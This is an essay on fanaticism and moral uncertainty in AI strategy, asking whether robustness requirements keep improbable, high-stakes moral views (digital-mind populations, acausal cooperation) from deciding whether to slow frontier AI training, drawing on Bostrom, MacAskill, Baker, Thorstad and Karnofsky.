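# Robustness requirements as a defence against fanatical moral views in AI strategy

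## Fanaticism, moral uncertainty and robustness requirements

Governments and AI companies have to decide whether to slow the training of the most capable AI systems. People disagree about this partly over facts, such as how likely these systems are to escape human control, and partly over morality. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) considers when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, from the standpoint of people alive now. In its simplest model, they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 years with it, because medicine would improve so much. Launching immediately then raises their life expectancy as long as the risk of it killing everyone is below about 97%. Moral views that also count people who may live later can favour a different choice. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) argues that every year of delay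 in settling space means an enormous number of good lives are never lived, but that utilitarians should still put safety ahead of speed, because so much depends on settlement happening at all.

The 2026 paper leaves out what Bostrom calls arcane considerations, which he thinks are important but hard to reason about. They include digital minds with moral status and theories of choice that count acausal effects. Acausal effects are supposed benefits or harms that arise because one's choice is evidence of, or logically linked to, choices elsewhere that it does not cause. Such considerations can involve far larger stakes than any in a calculation about life expectancy.

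Suppose, with invented numbers, that a minister puts 0.999 of her confidence in ordinary moral views, which together favour continuing at full speed by 10 units of moral importance. She puts the remaining 0.001 in a view on which vast numbers of future digital minds matter as much as living people, and on which slowing down is better by 1,000,000 units because it makes their existence a little more likely. If she weights each view by her confidence in it, continuing scores 9.99 and slowing scores 1,000. The view she gives a one-in-a-thousand chance therefore determines the result, as it would with any stakes above 9,990 units. Adding a rival view with the same 0.001 and even larger stakes in favour of speed would reverse the result again.

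One defence against fanaticism is a robustness requirement, which admits an intervention only if it is good according to all, or enough, of the moral views under consideration. The claim at issue is that this requirement stops improbable, high-stakes views from deciding AI strategy.

### Expected value and long shots

The expected value of an option is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. An introductory essay, *Tiny probabilities of great value*, illustrates this with charities. Charity A saves one person for certain. Charity B has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people, so it saves ten in expectation, and a donor who maximises expected value picks B. The same donor must also prefer Charity Z to Charity A, because Z has a 10⁻²⁶ probability of saving 10²⁷ people, which is also ten in expectation. Charity A is a safe bet, an option with a near-certain modest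 gain, and Charity Z is a long shot, an option with a very small chance of an enormous gain.

Fanaticism is the thesis that any sure good, however large, is worse than some tiny chance of a great enough good, however small the chance. The word is a technical term here and has nothing to do with zeal. Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, gives a formal statement, which comes to this:

> For every probability ε > 0 and every finite value v, there is a finite value V such that getting V with probability ε, and 0 otherwise, is better than getting v for certain.

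In the fanatical thesis, the probability ε and the sure good v are fixed before the size of the prize V is chosen. Anyone who maximises expected value and thinks that value has no upper limit must therefore accept the thesis, because any V greater than v/ε makes the gamble better than the sure good. A person can also reject expected value maximisation and still be a fanatic. Wilkinson argues for fanaticism from weaker premises, though other formal results count against it.

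In Wilkinson's own example, a donor with $2,000 can either prevent one death from malaria or fund research into computers made of positronium, an exotic form of matter that would be plentiful in the far future. There is a minute chance that the research will lead to infinitely many blissful digital minds, but only if it gets this donation. Even if that chance were 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, the research would have the higher expected value. The same is true if the number of lives is finite but large enough.

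The best-known case is *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009), a short dialogue whose name Bostrom credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. Pascal sensibly replies that the more money the mugger promises, the less likely he is to pay. The mugger then claims to have magical powers, and asks how likely it is that he has them and will keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to him. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days, which are worth 100 days in expectation, and Pascal hands over the wallet for an expected net gain of 99 days. The offer succeeds because Pascal commits himself to a probability before he hears the size of the prize. If his probability had kept falling as fast as the promise grew, the offer would never have become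 attractive.

### Moral uncertainty and swamping

Pascal's doubts concern a fact about the mugger. The minister's doubts are about morality, and whether the two call for the same treatment is itself a matter of dispute. Moral uncertainty means having some credence in several moral views that disagree about what to do, where a credence is a degree of belief from 0 to 1. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend the rule that the minister followed. Each view assigns each option a degree of choiceworthiness, the strength of the moral reasons for choosing it. The expected choiceworthiness of an option A is the average of these, weighted by credence:

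EC(A) = C₁W₁(A) + C₂W₂(A) + … + CₙWₙ(A)

Here Cᵢ is the credence in view i and Wᵢ(A) is how choiceworthy A is on that view. The sum makes sense only if the views share a scale, so that a unit of importance is the same size on each. Whether they do is controversial, and much of the book is about what to do when they don't.

Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, works through several cases with two views and two options. Comparing three of them shows that a view's influence on the total has little to do with whether the view is improbable.

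| Case | Credence in the higher-stakes view | Expected choiceworthiness of the option it favours | Expected choiceworthiness of the other option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the truth, or lying to avoid a trivial awkwardness | 1/3 | 4 | −32 |
| Two views that both see high stakes, one ten times higher | 0.49 | 49,000 | 5,100 |
| A moderate view and a fanatical one | 0.00001 | about 15 | about 10 |

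In every row, the less credible view prevails because more is at stake on it. This is called swamping, which happens when one view decides the overall verdict because its stakes are far larger than those of the others, whether or not its probability is tiny. Only the last row looks like fanaticism, and even that row is strictly just one instance, because fanaticism is the general thesis that a large enough prize can make up for any probability, however small.

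The distinction matters because many people want some swamping. Baker thinks someone in the middle row should clearly follow the 0.49 view, on which ten times as much is at stake and which is nearly as credible as its rival. A rule that prevented all swamping would get this case wrong. Many high-stakes views in AI strategy are also not fringe views. Baker lists longtermism, roughly the view that many present choices matter mostly for their effects on the far future, among the views that may well be true. Longtermism may swamp the decision of a policymaker who has a credence of 0.3 in it, but that credence is not what makes her case resemble Pascal's.

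Fanatical views can also have ordinary content. MacAskill and his co-authors favour an account on which multiplying all of a theory's stakes by a constant produces a distinct theory, called an amplification, that ranks every option in the same order. Baker points out that we usually judge moral theories by their verdicts and explanations, which cannot distinguish a theory from its amplifications. Ordinary moral views therefore have high-stakes amplifications, and it is hard to justify giving every one of them a credence of zero.

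Infinite stakes can let an unlikely moral view dominate a decision, and they can also leave the decision rule without an answer. In a case from *Moral Uncertainty*, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie, and he has a credence of 0.01 in an absolutist view on which lying is infinitely wrong. Maximising expected choiceworthiness rules out the lie. But Doug should also have some credence in a view on which letting the ten die is infinitely wrong, and then the rule gives no answer. Fanaticism as defined above is a problem even when the stakes are finite.

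### Three places where a small probability can enter

When someone calls a consideration "a tiny chance of something enormous", the tiny number is often a product of several others. It helps to keep three of them apart:

- **Moral credence** is the credence in the moral view itself, for instance that a digital mind counts for as much as a person.
- **Factual probability** is the probability of the facts that the view needs, for instance that vast numbers of such minds could exist.
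- **Difference-making probability** is the probability that one's own action changes the outcome, given those facts.

A moral view's contribution to the total is roughly the credence in that view, times the probability that the threat is real, times the probability that acting would make a difference if it is, times the value at stake. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021) gives separate figures for the two probabilities. A stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that a plague is coming, and that buying a £2 pint will keep a vaccine factory running. Pascal thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the plague is real and, if it is, a one-in-a-million chance that the pint will matter. Humanity's future might hold ten quadrillion lives, so the pint saves ten lives in expectation. If humanity has a 99% chance of dying out later anyway, the pint still saves a tenth of a life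 in expectation. This Pascal is certain of his moral view. A moral credence of 0.001 would reduce the original ten expected lives to a hundredth of a life.

Difference-making probability depends heavily on who is acting. It is large for a minister whose signature decides whether frontier training slows down and minute for a citizen who writes to her, even if both accept the same morality and forecasts. Small difference-making probabilities are also everywhere. Balfour's mugger goes on to argue that even the choice of a grocery shop has some remote bearing on human extinction. Pascal replies that such effects must cancel out. The mugger answers that they would have to cancel exactly, and that an expected-value maximiser must act on any remainder, however small.

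Low factual probabilities also differ in kind. In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek compares a man who offers to save a quadrillion people in another dimension by magic with a warlord who will release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Kaczmarek would refuse the first offer and accept the second even if they had the same expected value. Snow in Los Angeles is rare but consistent with how most people think the world works, whereas the magic would require them to abandon that view. On this proposal, people may ignore outlandish possibilities but must take merely unlikely ones into account.

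The line between moral credence and factual probability can be blurry. MacAskill and his co-authors imagine Sophie, who is sure that she should not eat an animal that is a person but unsure whether chickens are persons. She cannot tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. They find it bizarre that her decision should depend on the answer. Digital minds raise the same difficulty, since one may doubt that they feel anything or doubt that feeling is what counts. A robustness requirement, however, counts only moral views, not facts. If the doubt is classed as moral, concern for digital minds looks like a fringe view that other views can outvote under the rule. If the doubt is classed as factual, the same concern becomes a respectable moral view combined with an improbable forecast, and a project that depends on the forecast may pass.

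### Forms of a robustness requirement

The strictest form of the requirement is agreement on sign, meaning that the intervention must be at least as good as some baseline on every view with any credence. This resembles a principle that MacAskill and colleagues call Dominance, under which A is a more appropriate choice than B if A is more choiceworthy on some of the views a person has credence in and equally choiceworthy on the rest. But Dominance only makes agreement sufficient for preferring an option, whereas the strict requirement makes it necessary, which is much more demanding. In the minister's case, the requirement has the result its supporters would hope for, because slowing down is worse on the ordinary views and so cannot be justified by the 0.001 view alone. If the two sides were swapped, however, a slowdown with 0.999 of her credence behind it would be ruled out by the remaining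 0.001. The choice of baseline also matters, because if the baseline is training at full speed, a veto on slowing down amounts to a decision to carry on.

A looser form accepts an intervention if it is acceptable on views that together hold enough credence, say 0.8. An improbable view can then decide whether an intervention passes only if the credence behind the intervention is already close to the threshold. However, this rule ignores how strong the reasons are on each view. MacAskill and colleagues describe a choice by Susan, who is evenly split on whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters. Two of her options are permissible on one view and extremely wrong on the other, while the third is slightly wrong on both. They think she should take the third, as a hedge. The rule would exclude it because it is not acceptable on either view.

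The requirement can also take the form of a cap on any one view's influence. One version, which Baker discusses and rejects, rescales every view so that its scores have the same variance and then takes the credence-weighted average. With only two options, each view's scores end up 2 units apart. In the last row of the table, the moderate view then gives its option a lead of 1.99998, and the fanatical view reduces that lead by 0.00002. Baker objects that this method erases real differences in stakes as well as spurious ones. For example, a person with equal credence in a demanding duty to relieve famine and in a creed of taking it easy would have to weight the two equally. A moral parliament, in which imaginary delegates bargain with influence proportional to credence, limits each view's influence in another way. Arguments from human error, such as the case for cluster thinking (weighing many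 separate lines of argument with a limit on each), also favour some kind of cap.

Writing on AI policy already contains something close to a robustness requirement. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) look for changes of direction that make sense from many normative starting points. For example, they ask how the prospect of superintelligence should change the weight someone gives to economic equality, whatever that weight is now. The method doesn't require agreement on a policy, because people can agree on the direction of a change and still want different outcomes. It works only to the extent that the shifts follow a pattern across ideologies. They also exclude patterns that nobody would want in general form. If superintelligence gave every actor more reason to attack its rivals, the direction of change would be consistent, but a general policy of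 attacking more would be terrible.

Testing the claim about these requirements requires a criterion for when a moral view decides a strategy. A workable criterion is that a view decides the strategy if removing it, while keeping the relative credences of the other views fixed, would change which interventions are chosen. This covers cases where a view blocks a project or forces one through, as well as the subtler case where several interventions pass the screen and the high-stakes view determines which of them is funded.

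Two other remedies work directly on values and probabilities and don't require counting moral views. Bounded utility puts a ceiling and a floor on the scale used to weigh risky outcomes, so no outcome can count for more than a fixed amount. Small-probability discounting ignores possibilities whose probability falls below a threshold. Philosophers and economists developed both mainly for uncertainty about facts. MacAskill and colleagues expect that whatever works best there will probably work best for moral uncertainty too. Baker doubts that the transfer is so simple, because a person who is really unsure about morality will have some credence in views on which value has no ceiling, and she may also be unsure whether she ought to impose one.

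## Estimates of the stakes: digital populations and acausal effects

The minister's million units were an invented figure. Published estimates of what AI strategy could affect are far larger, with 16, 32 or 52 zeros. Most of them come from counting the people, many of them digital, who could live if civilisation lasted and spread through space. Large numbers also come from counting distant agents who make decisions in much the same way as oneself.

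### How many people could live

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom estimates how many possible lives are lost while the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, remains unsettled. The supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars. With very advanced technology, computers built around a star could perform about 10⁴² operations per second. A human brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁷, so each star could run 10²⁵ minds, and the supercluster 10³⁸ at once. If each mind lives for a century, then each century of delay means the loss of 10³⁸ possible lives, or roughly 3 × 10²⁸ per second. Bostrom also gives an estimate for readers who doubt that computers can have minds. It assumes ten billion biological humans around each star, and the loss is still more than ten trillion lives per second.

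In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom estimated the size of the whole future instead of a rate of loss. The last column of the table converts the figures into 100-year lives.

| Scenario | Bostrom's 2013 estimate | Lives |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity stays on Earth, a billion people at a time, for a billion years | 10¹⁶ lives | 10¹⁶ |
| Humanity spreads through space in biological form | 10³⁴ years of life | 10³² |
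| Humanity spreads through space and lives mainly in computers | 10⁵⁴ years of life | 10⁵² |

Counting digital minds multiplies the estimate by 10²⁰. Without them it is still 10³² lives, so a screen that removed only the concern for digital minds would leave a number large enough to outweigh almost any other consideration. These are all estimates of capacity, and the main objections are about whether anyone will fill it.

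### Speed, caution or better treatment

On the digital estimate, each year of delay in settling the supercluster loses 10³⁶ lives. Taken alone, this loss seems to favour building advanced AI as fast as possible, since AI might bring settlement forward. But if a settled supercluster would last a billion years, 10⁴⁵ lives are at stake, and cutting the risk of never settling it by one percentage point is worth 10⁴³ lives, as many as ten million years of delay would lose. Bostrom also equates one percentage point of risk with ten million years of delay, which is why he tells utilitarians to put safety first.

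Population size does not affect this comparison, because the loss from a year's delay and the value of lower risk are both proportional to it. The answer depends only on how long the settlement would last. If it would last a billion years, a one-year pause is worthwhile when it lowers the risk by more than one in a billion, whether the population is 10²³ biological people or 10³⁸ digital ones. The huge population matters when someone weighs either option against a benefit to people alive now.

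A pause could lower the risk of catastrophe by the threshold of one in a billion, but it could also raise the risk by that much, for instance by letting a less careful developer take the lead. Nobody can estimate the effect of a pause that precisely. In practice, the verdict depends on the forecaster's best guess about whether pausing makes catastrophe more or less likely, so two people with the same moral views and population figures can reach opposite conclusions.

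The same population can also make the treatment of digital minds the dominant concern. Suppose a bad digital life is as bad as a good one is good, and a policy shifts one percentage point of probability from a future with 10⁴⁵ bad lives to one with 10⁴⁵ good lives. The policy would be worth 2 × 10⁴³ good lives, twice as much as a one-percentage-point cut in extinction risk.

In *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* (2023), the philosopher Saad gives large simulations with conscious inhabitants about a 60% chance of becoming feasible if technological progress continues. He expects much of the positive value of the future to lie in scenarios with large-scale simulated paradises. But he also describes simulations that would be catastrophes, whether people ran them for research, entertainment, economic gain or threats. Some of these would involve no malice, because people might run many such simulations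 without believing that the inhabitants were conscious.

Which of these aims comes first depends on the moral view that someone combines with the number. A person who wants to prevent miserable lives, but is indifferent to whether extra happy people exist, sees no loss in delaying settlement. They might even oppose a project that lowers extinction risk, since survival would allow some of the 10⁴⁵ lives to go badly. A total utilitarian, who adds up everyone's welfare, would usually rank the same project first. If the minister has some credence in both views and applies strict agreement on sign, she must reject that project, partly because the number of possible lives is so large. She can still approve better treatment of whatever digital minds come to exist, and the large number remains a reason to fund it.

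### Which probability is small

On Bostrom's smallest estimate, 10¹⁶ lives, lowering the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point saves 10⁸ (100 million) lives in expectation (10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸). The small number here is the probability of making a difference to whether extinction happens. A private donor may have no more influence than that, though a large government probably has much more. A small probability is not always a reason to suspect a Pascal's mugging. The essay "Most* small probabilities aren't pascalian" observes that people routinely insure against one-in-a-million risks or act to prevent them, and contrasts this with acting on a 10⁻²⁰ chance of a prize of 10⁴⁰.

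On the largest estimate, even a tiny factual probability of reaching the digital future is enough to dominate the expected value of survival. Suppose someone has a credence of 10⁻¹⁸, one in a billion billion, that humanity will achieve the future with 10⁵² lives if it survives this century. That possibility alone makes survival worth at least 10³⁴ lives in expectation, which is 10¹⁸ times as much as a guaranteed Earth-only future. A sceptic would need a credence under 10⁻³⁶ to bring the digital future's contribution below the Earth-only figure, and it is hard to see what evidence could justify being that sure.

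Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, questions whether survival is worth nearly this much, because people who survive this century still have to survive the next one. In the simplest model, every century carries the same extinction risk r, and a century of civilisation has value v. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. Eliminating this century's risk raises it to v/r, a gain of exactly v whatever the value of r. At roughly present population levels, that gain is about 10¹⁰ lives rather than 10¹⁶.

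Higher estimates of risk tend to weaken the case for reducing it. If the risk is 1% per century, cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth v, but if it is 20% per century, the same cut is worth a twentieth of v. Thorstad, who extends a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, finds that this pattern tends to hold across a range of assumptions.

The large estimates depend on the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. In *A Stranger Priority?*, a thesis on the stranger implications of trying to do the most good, Carlsmith (2022) largely agrees that longtermism requires some such hypothesis. He finds it plausible, especially given what advanced AI might make possible.

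Another objection is that a civilisation able to support 10⁵² lives may choose to have far fewer, even if it survives for a long time, just as many families today have fewer children than they could afford.

Both objections lower the best guess, but a few very large possibilities can dominate an expected value. If the risk of extinction were 20% this century and zero afterwards, eliminating this century's risk would add 2 × 10¹⁵ lives in expectation, even on the Earth-only estimate. A credence of one in a thousand in that scenario still contributes 2 × 10¹² lives, two hundred times what the constant-risk model allows. Doubts about population also do little to reduce the stakes. If our descendants used only a billionth of the capacity in the digital estimate, there would still be 10⁴³ of them.

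Uncertainty about the size of the future also pushes the average up. Suppose a best estimate of 10³⁰ future people is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low. The average of 10²⁹ and 10³¹ is about 5 × 10³⁰, five times the original estimate. If the error could be a factor of 100,000 either way, the average is about 5 × 10³⁴, which is 50,000 times the original estimate.

The arithmetic is right, though it assumes that errors are symmetrical in orders of magnitude. The larger problem is that it replaces a claim people could argue about with a small probability that nobody can check. Assigning 0.1% to the time of perils is not evidence for it. There is also no obvious way to choose between a credence of 10⁻¹⁸ and one of 10⁻³⁰ in the largest future, and the choice changes the result by a factor of a trillion. A scenario in which survival leads to 10⁵² miserable lives would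 cancel the whole sum if it had the same credence as the happy one. The happy scenario may be much more credible, but the minister's policy would then depend on the relative odds of two futures she considers nearly impossible.

So this answer to Thorstad works only for someone who already lets an unlikely factual possibility determine the average. The moral view behind it, that every life counts equally whenever it occurs, need not be implausible, and a robustness requirement does not screen forecasts.

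### Choices as evidence about other choices

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher Carlsmith quotes, compares this kind of reasoning to a "train to crazy town". Some people get off before astronomical populations become their only concern, and others stay on. Carlsmith argues that the reasoning goes well beyond that point, because the same willingness to follow large numbers leads to the possibility that we live in a simulation and to the ethics of infinite universes. It also leads towards considering acausal effects.

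The standard illustration is a prisoner's dilemma between twins. Two AI systems run identical code, cannot communicate, and must each cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 units if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Causal decision theory recommends the act that is likely to cause the best outcome. Defecting brings one unit more whatever the twin does, so the causal theorist defects. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that provides the best evidence of a good outcome. Because the twin runs the same code, cooperating is strong evidence that the twin cooperates too, so the evidential theorist is in effect choosing between 3 units and 1, and cooperates. With these payoffs, cooperating has the higher evidential expected value whenever the probability that the two systems make the same choice is above two-thirds.

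More philosophers accept causal decision theory than evidential decision theory. In *The Evidentialist’s Wager* (2021), MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues argue that altruists should usually act on evidential decision theory even if they think it is probably false. In their main case, Moral Newcomb, box A contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B contains ten doses if a predictor who is right 99% of the time expected the agent to take only B. It is empty if she expected the agent to take both.

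On the evidential theory, taking only box B saves 9.9 lives in expectation (0.99 × 10) and taking both boxes saves 1.1 (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 11), so taking only box B is better by 8.8 lives. On the causal theory, the contents are already fixed, so taking both is better by 1 life. An agent with 1% credence in the evidential theory who weights each theory by her credence will take both boxes, because 1% of 8.8 is much less than 99% of 1.

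The universe is probably very big and may contain many other agents who face similar problems and think about them in similar ways. If taking only box B makes each of them one percentage point more likely to do the same, each adds 0.088 lives to the stakes on the evidential theory. They add nothing to the stakes on the causal theory, because the original agent has no causal influence on them. With N such agents, the evidential stakes are 8.8 + 0.088N, so they grow relative to the causal stakes as N increases.

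| Weakly correlated agents | Lives at stake on the evidential theory | Credence in that theory at which the two options tie |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.8 | about 10% |
| 1,025 | 99 | 1% |
| 1 million | about 88,000 | about 1 in 88,000 |
| 1 billion | about 88 million | about 1 in 88 million |

MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues give the second row as their example. They consider its assumptions conservative, given Bostrom's 2013 figures for how many people may exist in future. They also state a moderate principle, which is to follow the theory with much higher stakes if the credences are not very different. But the last two rows apply the same arithmetic to credences that are very different.

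In an infinite universe, the limit disappears. On one way of handling infinite value, an agent compares the expected value of two acts in ever larger regions around her and prefers the act that eventually stays ahead. As the regions expand, the evidential stakes grow without bound while the causal stakes stay fixed, so any credence above zero in evidential decision theory is enough to settle the choice, which amounts to fanaticism about a decision theory. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues acknowledge that this method has a serious flaw, because it conflicts with the principle that a world is better if someone in it is better off and nobody is worse off.

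### What the Wager needs

The agent has to be altruistic, since a selfish one gains nothing from doses of a cure in another galaxy. She must also be right to hedge between decision theories instead of following the one she finds most credible. The case for hedging is mostly intuitive. If box A held only a stick of gum and box B might hold a million doses, most people would feel the causal theorist was risking too much for the gum. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues also imagine a book from the year 10,000 that reveals the correct decision theory and costs $5. Refusing to buy it before a life-and-death choice would seem reckless. Yet under any one theory taken alone, the $5 would be wasted, because the agent already knows what that theory recommends.

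Hedging has a regress problem, however, because a rule for handling uncertainty about decision theories is itself a decision theory, which a person can also doubt. *The Evidentialist's Wager* assumes that this problem has a solution and leaves open whether people should hedge at all.

Stakes are easier to compare between the causal and evidential theories than between rival moral theories. The causal and evidential theories can use the same scale of value, since they differ only in the probabilities they multiply the values by. The paper uses a case called Evil Twin to show that this shared scale does not always favour the evidential theory. An agent can win money for a good charity. The agent's twin, who always makes the same choice, plays for half the amounts and gives the winnings to a charity that does equal and opposite harm. The causal stakes are $10,000, while the twin's harm reduces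 the evidential stakes from $9,600 to $4,800, so the shared scale favours the causal theory in this case.

One objection is that distant agents could be anti-correlated with this agent, tending to take both boxes when it takes one. An exact balance between correlated and anti-correlated agents would cancel the effect, but MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues think such a balance would be a striking coincidence. If anti-correlated agents are in the majority, the evidential theory recommends taking both boxes, and its stakes still determine the choice. Balfour's mugger gives a similar answer when Pascal hopes that remote effects will cancel out. This reply defends the size of the evidential stakes, but it makes their direction depend on which kind of distant agent is more common, which cannot be observed.

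The Wager matters less for AI strategy than the size of its stakes might imply. If slowing down is best on both causal and evidential decision theory, a million similar civilisations raise the stakes without changing the choice. The theories are most likely to disagree about a race. A company that slows down alone may lose its lead and barely lower the risk, in which case causal reasoning favours carrying on. But if its rivals reason in much the same way, its slowing down is evidence that they will too, as in the twins' dilemma. Similar companies on distant planets would strengthen this case for slowing down. However, a company that knows its rivals well may already have better evidence about what they will do, and its own choice would then add little.

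The small probability in the Wager is a credence in a decision theory, which is not obviously a moral view or a factual claim. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues note that one could treat causal utilitarianism and evidential utilitarianism as two moral theories. Other moral views could then outvote the evidential one under a robustness requirement. If decision theory is instead separate from morality, the acausal stakes will count under every moral view that gives weight to distant people. Several of the minister's ordinary views could then favour an intervention for acausal reasons, and her screen would record this as broad agreement.

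### Cooperation across a large universe

The Wager concerns agents who face the same problem and, in the main case, want the same thing. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, extends correlated choice to agents with different values. The paper starts from Douglas Hofstadter's idea of superrationality, which says that a player in a prisoner's dilemma against a sufficiently similar opponent should cooperate, because this makes the opponent more likely to cooperate. Modern physics suggests that we live in a very large universe or a multiverse, which would contain other civilisations that reason like this. Oesterheld concludes that if we care about what happens where they live, we should take their values into account, because this makes them more likely to take ours into account.

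The parties do not need to communicate or check whether the others kept a bargain. Nor do the beneficiaries need to be able to return the favour, because helping a civilisation that can do nothing for us may still be evidence that a third civilisation, in a similar position, helps us.

In an invented example, half of the distant civilisations care only about happiness and half only about knowledge. Each can use its resources to produce 10 units of its own goal, or choose a mixed project that produces 8 units of happiness and 8 of knowledge. A pair of civilisations, one of each kind, produces 10 units of each good if both specialise and 16 of each if both choose the mixed project, so both gain by their own standards.

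But a happiness-lover who mixes gives up 2 units of happiness at home, and so does each like-minded civilisation that does the same. Only knowledge-lovers who also mix offset these losses, each adding 8 units. In a large universe with equal numbers on both sides, mixing is therefore evidence of more total happiness only if the choice is more than a quarter as strong as evidence about knowledge-lovers as it is about other happiness-lovers. A larger universe multiplies the gains and losses alike, so it cannot make mixing worthwhile when the ratio is below a quarter.

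DiGiovanni (2025) raises an objection closely related to this ratio in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*. He sketches a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who do not. He doubts that evidential cooperation can guide humans or early AI systems, and probably advanced superintelligences too. The objection does not dispute evidential decision theory or the large universe. It questions only the kind of correlation that trade between different values requires, which makes it harder to answer by multiplying a small credence by a large number.

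Defenders think the argument is sounder than it looks. In its list of objections and replies, *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* answers the objection that the idea is weird by saying that its core combines two reasonable thoughts. Even so, the institutional commitment is small. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which did some of the research together with its predecessor, states in its *Overview* that the topic is not currently one of its priorities.

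Some people give related considerations serious weight. By 2025, one long-standing participant in these debates considered influence through copies of oneself in simulations about as important as influence on an unsimulated world, having given it much less weight in 2010. This was partly because humanity now seemed more likely to go through the transition to advanced AI blindly, which made the unsimulated world a less promising place to have influence. In practice, the change mostly meant thinking and writing with possible simulators in mind as an extra audience. Saad proposes a more ambitious strategy against a wide range of catastrophic risks, which combines the Wager with the argument that we may be living in a simulation. He also thinks the risk of someone shutting our simulation down weakens the case for work on the far future.

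Oesterheld's own recommendations are mild: more ordinary causal cooperation, moral pluralism, moral reflection, and ensuring that our smarter descendants cooperate acausally across the universe. If those descendants are AI systems, the last recommendation counts against locking in one group's values early and in favour of building systems that can work out what distant civilisations want. Most of this would easily pass a robustness requirement, since many moral views already approve of pluralism and reflection. The acausal argument could still determine which of the approved projects the minister funds first because, on that argument, the values of a whole universe are at stake in the project that trains AI systems to cooperate with civilisations they will never meet.

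## Arguments from human error for limiting any one view

The figure of 10⁵² lives and the acausal stakes both come from long chains of guesses, in which people often make mistakes. This is the best argument for refusing to let one view decide a strategy, and it doesn't require showing that the view is false or even unlikely. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made this argument in 2014 to explain why GiveWell took global health, farm animals and global catastrophes seriously without first settling which mattered most.

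### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*, Karnofsky contrasts two ways of making a decision. A sequence thinker builds a single model, makes a best guess at each step and accepts whatever follows. A cluster thinker looks at the decision from several perspectives and weighs their recommendations against each other, limiting how much any uncertain perspective can count.

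His example compares Charity A, which vaccinates children against rotavirus, with Charity B, which funds basic research that might make space colonisation more likely. The sequence thinker estimates the lives each charity saves per dollar, then discounts both estimates. She halves A's figure because the evidence may be overstated, and halves it again because of doubts about the organisation. She cuts B's figure by 95% because it is so speculative, then by 75% because of doubts about the organisation, then by 80% because experts seem to prefer A, and then by another 95% because charities like A have a better record. These discounts divide A's estimate by 4 and B's by 8,000, so B still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times A's, which it easily could be if the estimate counts astronomical future populations.

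The cluster thinker considers the same facts but counts B's high expected value as only a weak point in its favour, because the calculation is so uncertain. She has more confidence in the other signals (the better organisation, the expert opinion and the track record), so she chooses A.

For Karnofsky, how much a perspective can count depends on its robustness, which is roughly the chance that its conclusion would stay the same if the person considering it had more information, more perspectives and more intelligence. A robustness requirement instead concerns agreement between moral views. A project could meet that requirement and still lack robustness in Karnofsky's sense if every moral view favoured it because of the same shaky forecast.

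Limiting a perspective's weight also differs from calling it improbable. On Karnofsky's account, an uncertain argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty gets no more weight than an equally uncertain argument that it is ten times as promising. A cluster thinker may limit an argument's weight without finding a flaw in it or assigning it a probability. She will give it more weight if further work makes it less uncertain, for instance by reaching the same conclusion through quite different lines of reasoning.

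Karnofsky gives several reasons to expect better decisions from limiting any one view. One is that a single bad step can ruin a long argument. The economist Robin Hanson's case for cryonics, freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, has ten steps, each with a probability of 50% to 80%, which gives a combined probability between 0.1% and 11%. If one step should have a probability of 10⁻⁵, the combined estimate is too high by a factor of at least 50,000. Another reason is that good forecasting systems combine several models. If one model differed from the others by a factor of 10¹⁰, a coding error would be a more likely explanation than a discovery.

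Karnofsky's most persuasive example is a drunk person who has thought of an argument for jumping from a height. Adjusting their estimates for drunkenness would not help much, since they would be making the adjustments while drunk. A fixed limit on what any uncertain argument can justify would protect them better. Karnofsky admits that the analogy gets weaker the more reason people have to trust their own judgement, but warns that they can easily overrate it.

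### How extreme estimates shrink

Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, gives a formal version of the argument. It is Bayesian, meaning that it treats a new estimate as evidence to combine with a prior, which is what one believed beforehand. Suppose that each model i gives an estimate eᵢ with a standard deviation of uᵢ, and that the errors are normal and independent. The combined estimate is then:

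E = (e₁/u₁² + … + eₙ/uₙ²) / (1/u₁² + … + 1/uₙ²)

A model with twice the error therefore counts a quarter as much. The prior can be one of the models.

For example, a funder might rate projects by how much good they do compared with a typical project, on a scale where each step is a factor of ten. Her prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so she expects about two-thirds of projects to be between a tenth as good and ten times as good as the typical one. Someone then calculates that a certain project is ten billion times as good, which is 10 on her scale, and she thinks the calculation has a standard error of 5. The prior gets a weight of 1 and the calculation a weight of 1/25, or 0.04, so the combined estimate is 0.4/1.04, or about 0.38. This gives the project a median value of about 2.4 times that of a typical one. Its mean value rises from about 14 before the calculation to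 about 31. The mean is higher than the median because an upward error adds more value than an equal downward error on her scale removes.

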